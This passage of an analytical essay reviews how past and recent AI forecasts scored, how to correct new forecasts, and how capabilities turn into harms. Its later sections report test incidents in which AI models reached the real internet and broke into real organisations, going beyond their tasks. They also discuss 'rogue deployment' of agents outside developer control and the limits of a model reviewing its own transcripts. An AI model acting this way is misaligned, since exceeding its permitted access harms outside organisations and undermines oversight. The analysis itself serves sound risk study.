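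2. Collect all the forecasts in the class, including cautious, dull and pessimistic ones. If that is impossible, use a set that somebody fixed in advance, such as the answers to a survey.
3. Score what the technology could do separately from whether people adopted it.
4. For each miss, record whether the event happened later, and how much later.
5. Keep forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed in a separate pile.

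A list of failures can't give a base rate, because it leaves out the successes. If people had made 60 correct predictions alongside Keenable's 44 misses, the failure rate would be 42%. With 400 correct predictions, it would be 10%. Large collections can be unrepresentative too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one set of 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and the guests of one interviewer.

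Complete sets of predictions give different results from selected ones. In a 2016 survey, AI experts predicted when AI would reach each milestone on a fixed list. Levermore (2023) scored their answers and found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at playing games and in robotics. Brooks made dated predictions in 2018 and has graded them every year since. Keenable lists him as one of the two pessimists, for saying that the deep-learning era would end by 2020. By his own grading, his predictions held up well and were, overall, slightly too optimistic. One successful prediction was that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023.

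The forecasts above show how much the choice of reference class matters. The table leaves out the prediction about psychology, which was more about psychologists than machines.

| Reference class | Right at the deadline | Right by now |
|---|---|---|
| General machine intelligence: Simon, Good, Minsky | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3, or 1 if today's AI satisfies Minsky |
| One task each: chess, theorem, music, Brin's cars | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4, or 4 with Cope's music |
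| All seven, plus Lee's bet and Brooks's "no earlier than 2023" | 2 of 9 | 5 to 7 of 9 |
| The 1972 survey, on whether human-level AI would take more than 20 years | About 73% | About 73% |

A sceptic can accurately quote the first row, and an optimist the second. Most of these forecasts are in the table because they are famous, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to forecasts outside it. Only the survey row counts everyone who was asked.

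The failure rate also depends on when the forecasts are scored. In 1992 the survey's rate was 27%, because only the shortest forecasts had expired. By 2022 the 20-to-50-year forecasts had also expired, and the rate was 59%. Short deadlines expire first, so an early score mostly reflects the boldest forecasters.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too imprecise to score, and the facts needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

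### Whether "they were wrong before" means "they are wrong now"

The record of past predictions is good reason to distrust a date that rests on an expert's intuition. Researchers also repeatedly mistook success on a simple problem for the first step towards a general solution. A forecaster who names a date now should be able to explain why they aren't making the same mistake.

But an unreliable forecast is different from evidence for the opposite. Bayes' rule gives the effect of hearing one:

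odds after = odds before × P(forecast | AI is near) / P(forecast | AI is not near)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI is near, or odds of 1 to 4, and then researchers announce that it is. If researchers are equally likely to say this whether or not it is true, the chance stays at 20%. If they are twice as likely to say it when it is true, the odds become 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. A history of false alarms suggests that these two likelihoods are closer together, so a new announcement should raise the estimate by less. An announcement should lower the estimate only if researchers are less likely to make it when human-level AI is near than when it isn't, and nothing in the record suggests that.

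Until an event happens for the first time, every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed. All 15 of the expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had failed by 2012, and they would have failed whether human-level AI was two years away or two hundred. In 1996, a year before Deep Blue won, every expired forecast of a computer chess champion had failed too.

Today's forecasters are partly justified in placing themselves in another class, since they extrapolate measured abilities instead of relying on intuition. METR's time horizons measure what models can do, and a forecast for the next six months gets the quick feedback that Good and Minsky lacked. But a trend line isn't enough to set them apart, because all three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 also extrapolated trends in computing power and assumed that intelligence would follow once machines had as much computing power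 as a brain. The 2027 forecasts combine measured trends with an assumption about self-improvement that closely resembles Good's, so it is fairer to compare them with both classes than to pick one.

How late a forecast was matters as much as whether it missed. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for chess, and it took almost forty, about four times as long. Brin allowed five years, and the first public service took about eight, or 1.6 times as long. Stretching a forecast of December 2027 by the same factors gives a range from mid-2028 to the end of 2030. The real range should be wider, because both of these forecasts eventually came true, and some never do. Even if the 2027 forecast came true only at the end of 2030, a safeguard that takes five years to prepare would not be ready by then if work began today.

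## How forecasts made since 2020 have scored

Most of the older predictions survive because they are famous. Since 2020, researchers have collected forecasts more carefully, by asking many people the same precise question and waiting to see what happened. In most of these contests and surveys, people underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most of the best-known public predictions from the same years overestimated it.

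### Professional forecasters

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had $5,000 in prizes.

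The forecasters predicted that the best scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH, up from a record of 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. In log-odds, AI improved almost four times as much on MATH as the forecasters had expected. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

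Luck made the error on MATH look bigger, because the record result came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also stopped people from entering very wide ranges. But Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, didn't have that restriction and was also too cautious. Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score by then would beat the one AI actually reached in 2022.

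On one of the four benchmarks, however, AI improved somewhat less than the forecasters predicted. That benchmark tests whether image-recognition software still works when someone has altered the pictures to fool it.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' predictions, and put Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models' methods should already give 74.2%. AI experts did better than professional forecasters, the opposite of what he had expected. He thinks he misjudged the experts because he was going by casual conversations, and that they take more care when they write down a number for a prize. Experts who choose to enter a contest may also be better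 forecasters than those who don't.

### Superforecasters and experts in one tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

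The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
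| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a forecaster is well calibrated, things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Here all four happened, but they aren't four independent tests, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected them to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

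Individual participants failed to beat the two strongest benchmarks, which were simple rules that either predict no change or extend the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A forecaster who departs from a measured trend should therefore have a specific reason.

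The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust, but people who scored well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who scored badly. So nobody can defend a high or low estimate of extinction risk by pointing to the tournament's best short-term forecasters. A link between accuracy and worry could still appear when the next set of questions comes due in 2030.

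### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks for new forecasts every month. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

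The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only about 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. In an October 2026 article comparing such forecasts with later results, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer and panel member Benjamin Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

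Experts made a similar error on programming problems, but it is less striking. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

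The caution came from staying close to an older, slower trend, as the forecasts of METR's time horizons show. When LEAP asked about them in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Doubling every 196 days, the rate since 2019, would bring it to 3.7 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 129 days, the rate since 2023, would bring it to 5.9 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, both close to the older trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Naam's figure for the same model, about four hours, is already above both medians.

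For later dates, the experts predicted slower progress than either trend. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the slower trend reaches that length in August 2027.

AI revenue and the use of AI at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Part of that second error came from the baseline the survey showed people for late 2024, which was 2%. A later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%.

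LEAP has also asked when AI will overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a contest between human and machine forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that people who extended the trend had expected AI to overtake them in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found AI and superforecasters about level. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, but a separate contest had a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was not statistically significant.

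### The mistake in LEAP's scenario question

For the panel's most quoted result, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the first release of the results described this as the chance of rapid progress.

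A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone certain that progress will end up near the boundary between moderate and rapid might expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid". Someone else might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for it. Both could write 23, though only the first is sure of the outcome. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, so it is wrong to quote it as a probability.

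Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less still had to vote for "slow" as the nearest match, so readers can't tell from the answers who expected modest progress and who expected almost none.

### AI researchers

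AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2016 respondents did well on a list of 32 milestones. When the blogger Scott Alexander scored them in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, they had been too early on six and too late on six. He found that the 2022 respondents, who answered the same questions, did much worse. Nine milestones had happened by then, all sooner than the median forecast. For eight of them, the researchers had given AI less than a 10% chance of getting there so early.

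Some of those milestones had already been reached. A program had beaten poker champions in 2019, yet the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The tasks they expected AI to master first were also hardly more likely than the others to be mastered first.

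Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds about right for how hard a task seems. If so, a task that seems six years away in 2016 will still seem six years away in 2022. The evidence partly supports this, since the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2016 the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when they were asked about every occupation instead.

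The largest miss is in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The LEAP experts came closer, giving a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, though a quarter of them put the chance below 30%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

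### Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon

People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it have been more accurate about benchmarks. The AI Digest, a newsletter, surveyed 421 of them at the start of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

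They predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate on the other benchmarks. Measured in log-odds, AI improved 1.9 times as much as they expected on Cybench, a set of hacking contests, and 1.4 times as much on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use, but only 0.7 times as much on SWE-bench Verified.

Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. They predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it reached $30.4 billion. As with LEAP's question about work, the survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure would have raised a typical optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when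 about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, who have some of the earliest expected dates for human-level AI, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All three did well overall but predicted too much progress on at least one of the benchmarks. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a year or so revealed little about whose long-range view was right.

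The project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, raised this to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while SWE-bench scores, OpenAI's valuation and the help AI gives to AI research were behind. The overall figure depends on the method, since February's 65% came from averaging the categories, and averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%.

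A pace can be turned into dates:

actual date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between December 2027 and June 2029. At 90%, they would happen between March 2027 and April 2028. The formula assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as compute grew more slowly, but by November their project had moved its forecasts earlier again.

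Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how uneven the errors can be. In January she listed easier tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. By August, according to her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, more than the easier forecast required, and had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, one of the harder tasks. But it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, one of the easier tasks, and it was far from being able to plan a wedding. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but warned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

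### Bold public predictions

Every year a post on the forum LessWrong grades public predictions about AI. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated progress, one was partly right, and one, Taylor's own, underestimated progress. The only clear success was the sceptic Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

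Company leaders made some of the failed predictions. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor grades this as false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code isn't a useful measure. Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant, so the claim is hard to score.

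Grading a prediction as true or false doesn't show how close it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but OpenAI published its solution to one about nine months after his deadline. The median date predicted by researchers was about 28 years after that. Marcus, who was right about the list of tasks, had dismissed a similar forecast by Eric Schmidt as "pure fantasy".

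The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, makes about ten predictions each year for the following 12 months and grades them itself. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 came true (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. In the reports since 2020, 26 of 55 came true (47%). That rate would be excellent if the events were unlikely, and most of the predictions were specific, such as a particular merger or a spending threshold, but we can't judge it without knowing how likely each event was. Counting a partly right prediction as half, the report scored 75% on industry but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. Many misses came true later, such as a forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training one model.

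### Why the two records seem to conflict

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024 | A problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 | Too slow |
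| LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | 4% of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | $16 billion in AI company revenue | $30.4 billion | Too low |
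| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | 2% of Americans most worried about technology | About 0.6% | Too high |
| AI 2027, 2025 | A month-by-month path to superintelligence | 65% to 90% of that pace | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not in any useful sense | Too fast |

Much of the conflict comes from whose predictions were sampled. A panel includes every member's answer, while a collection of public predictions includes only those that people thought worth announcing. Suppose 100 people guess when AI will pass a certain test. Their median guess is 2032, but AI passes it in 2028, so the median is four years too late. If people repeat only the guesses of the ten who said 2026, every prediction in the public record will be too early. Taylor warns of this selection effect in her own list.

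Scoring forecasts early also biases the two records in opposite directions. It exposes errors in the boldest public predictions, as it did with the older forecasts. But a forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, while it can't be proved too high until 2030. LEAP's early results are therefore more likely to reveal underestimates of progress. The median expert also expects that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of American work hours and self-driving cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, and nobody can know yet whether those forecasts are too high. Questions with a fixed date that has passed, such as those of Steinhardt and the AI Digest, are fairer evidence. They mostly show underestimates too, though smaller ones in 2025 than in 2022.

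The rest of the difference comes from what people were forecasting. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue have usually been too low, while forecasts of AI's effects on society have often been too high. Public alarm rose less than expected, and, to take one of Taylor's examples, no agent replaced half of white-collar workers within six months. Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Adoption doesn't fit neatly into either group, because use at work and spending on AI both grew faster than expected. The overestimates have been more about what AI use would quickly change than about how fast it would spread.

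### How to correct a new forecast

These errors suggest rough corrections, which apply only to forecasts similar to the ones scored.

| Kind of forecast | Cautious correction |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters or mixed experts on a benchmark | Use the recent measured trend as the central estimate and their median as the slow case |
| Close followers of AI on a benchmark within a year | Keep their median but allow for errors in both directions |
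| AI researchers on the date of a milestone | Give the date little weight, and check whether AI has already reached the milestone |
| AI companies' revenue | Update the starting figure and use recent growth, without automatically doubling the forecast |
| Company leaders on what AI will do within months | Multiply the waiting time by one to three |
| The AI 2027 scenario | Divide the time since April 2025 by 0.65 to 0.9 |
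| Sudden changes in jobs, public opinion or disasters | Start from no change and ask for specific evidence |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | No correction, because short-run accuracy hasn't predicted anything about these views |

Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Nobody has tested this factor of up to three on claims about the next three or five years, and it fails for claims about the whole economy, which often haven't come true even after three times the predicted wait.

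Forecasts that were too low in the past shouldn't lead readers to adjust every new forecast upward. Forecasters underestimated revenue by about half in 2025, but Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he gave too little weight to the faster trend since 2024 and misread small gains on low benchmark scores, but had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025. Moving his forecasts earlier now would correct for the same mistakes twice.

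All these corrections come from a few years in which AI mostly improved faster than its earlier trend. If progress slowed, the forecasters who had been too cautious would become more accurate, and correcting their forecasts for caution would make them worse. Widening a forecast's range is safer than moving its middle. The 2022 researchers missed eight of nine milestones by more than their stated uncertainty allowed, and Steinhardt says novices usually make their ranges too narrow.

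The forecasts people most want to use are also the hardest to correct for past errors. In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AI that outperforms about 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, with 2050 as the middle date if it happens. The same panel had expected progress on FrontierMath more than four years later than it came, which is a reason to give earlier dates more weight than its median implies. But this question covers every desk job, including the kind of work where Cotra found AI slower to improve, so we can't tell from the panel's errors in mathematics how much earlier the date should be.

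## Getting from a capability to a harm

A correct forecast of AI's abilities doesn't settle whether AI will harm anyone. This may be one reason people's accuracy on short-run questions hasn't predicted how much they worry about long-run catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a path to catastrophe into an initial failure, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. An AI system that could shut down a country's banks could cause severe disruption, but someone arguing that it could cause extinction would also have to explain why people scattered across the world couldn't adapt and survive.

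### Access, behaviour, obstacles and defences

Four conditions must usually be met before a capability leads to harm. Someone must have access to the system, or the system must have access to something it could damage. A user must want to do harm, or the system must tend to behave badly. The attempt must overcome practical obstacles, such as the need for materials or skilled help. Finally, it must get past other people's defences.

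Access is hard to restrict for long. In a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that many companies secured their systems while Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026. But Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that people without permission got into the restricted model. Competitors can also build something similar. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. If so, one company's restraint could have delayed the spread of that capability by roughly seven months at most.

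For misuse, the second link depends on what people try to do, and Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. For loss of control, the link depends on how the model behaves, though a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview could be both its most aligned model (the one that best does what its developers intend) and the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give it more important work and supervise it less. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times the damage, the expected damage rises by half.

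Obstacles differ from one harm to another. An attacker can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, while making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory work.

Defences can fail through neglect. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who estimated the risk by assuming the filters were always on was wrong for those eleven months, though this isn't evidence that any contractor wanted a weapon.

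Even a tiny risk per use adds up. If each use of a system has a chance q of ending in serious harm, the chance that at least one of n uses does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is one in 10 million. A million uses carry a risk of about 10%, and 10 million uses carry a risk of 63%. Wider access raises n, while better behaviour, harder obstacles and stronger defences lower q. The formula holds only if the uses are independent, and they often aren't. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so failures can come in clusters, and one repair can prevent many of them.

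### How quickly AI spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. They think many heads of AI companies overlook this, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models' progress. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

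Their main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, then ask whether anyone could make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Anyone who predicts that AI's effects will come slowly therefore needs a reason to think the bottleneck will last.

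Narayanan and Kapoor had made a longer case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

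Software has fewer regulators than medicine, but even there AI has increased coding more than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If 180% were the typical gain, the speed-up formula used earlier for AI research would imply that about 64% of the work behind a release gets no faster with AI. That work might include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. Programmers may also be writing more code for projects they never release.

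AI's effect is even harder to find in the economy as a whole. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). This figure doesn't separate out AI's contribution, and productivity might have grown less without AI, but it makes a large boost so far unlikely.

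Many experts expect AI's boost to the economy to stay small. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, summarises a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public by Karger and colleagues. Respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress, only AI insiders expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

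Scott Alexander also thinks diffusion is hard, but he expects much stronger AI to arrive before it is complete. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has spread faster so far. AI could also do much of its own installation by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation.

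His median date for AI that can do most knowledge work is 2034, and he gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four more years to outperform the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Adding his medians gives rough dates of 2038 for superhuman AI and 2044 for the halfway point of diffusion. On those dates, offices and hospitals would still be adapting to the earlier AI when far stronger systems arrived.

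These numbers are personal judgements, and Alexander says that nobody knows how fast AI will improve itself. He also thinks an AI takeover would probably require wide adoption, unless the system were much more powerful. So someone who accepts his order of events could still believe that slow adoption would give people more time to prevent a takeover.

### Harms that need no wide adoption

Some harms can happen only after AI has spread widely, while others need a single user.

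| Harm | Who has to use AI first | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread loss of office jobs | Most large employers | Regulation, the time it takes to reorganise work |
| People gradually losing control of their institutions | Many companies and governments | Taking decisions back from AI while that is still possible |
| A biological attack | One small group | Lack of materials or laboratory skill, screening by suppliers |
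| A damaging computer attack | One small group | Good security, quick repairs |
| AI agents escaping control inside an AI company | The company that built them | Monitoring, limits on what the agents can reach |

Slow productivity growth provides evidence about the harms in the top two rows but almost none about the other three. Slow diffusion can even make those three worse, because a criminal group can start using a new model in a day, while a hospital may take months to update its software.

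This is an objection to people who dismiss all AI risk because adoption is slow. It is a weaker objection to Kapoor and colleagues, who expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a capability that could do harm quickly. Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that if anyone with a credit card could use it, attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software, though he acknowledged taking Anthropic's word for this. Epoch AI's mixed assessment supports only part of the claim, because an attacker has to find an unknown flaw before exploiting it, and the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. But organisations often leave known flaws unrepaired, and a gain in exploitation alone would help an attacker use those.

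AI models also entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, when no customer was using them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Their safeguards were off, as is standard in these tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

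Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company later backed away from that explanation. Both the error and the models' behaviour mattered, because the misconfiguration gave the models access and their recklessness led them to misuse it.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's first review of its own tests found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. But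 Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of those models may never have had it, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models behaved better in Anthropic's tests.

One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour like its own.

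Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't establish a pattern across the industry. Meta and Google have since confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). These cases show that a model doesn't have to be widely adopted to carry out a real intrusion. They are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because Anthropic's and the UK institute's models were working on hacking exercises with their safeguards off, and breaking into a few organisations is far from disabling a country.

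Other research looks at AI companies' everyday use of their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without their developer's knowledge or control, known as "rogue deployment". In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own use of them than through customers' use.

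### Why "AI is safe today" is partly a forecast

A claim that a model is safe is partly about the future, because people rely on it for as long as they use the model, and often when they judge its successor. How long the claim stays true depends on why the model was judged safe.

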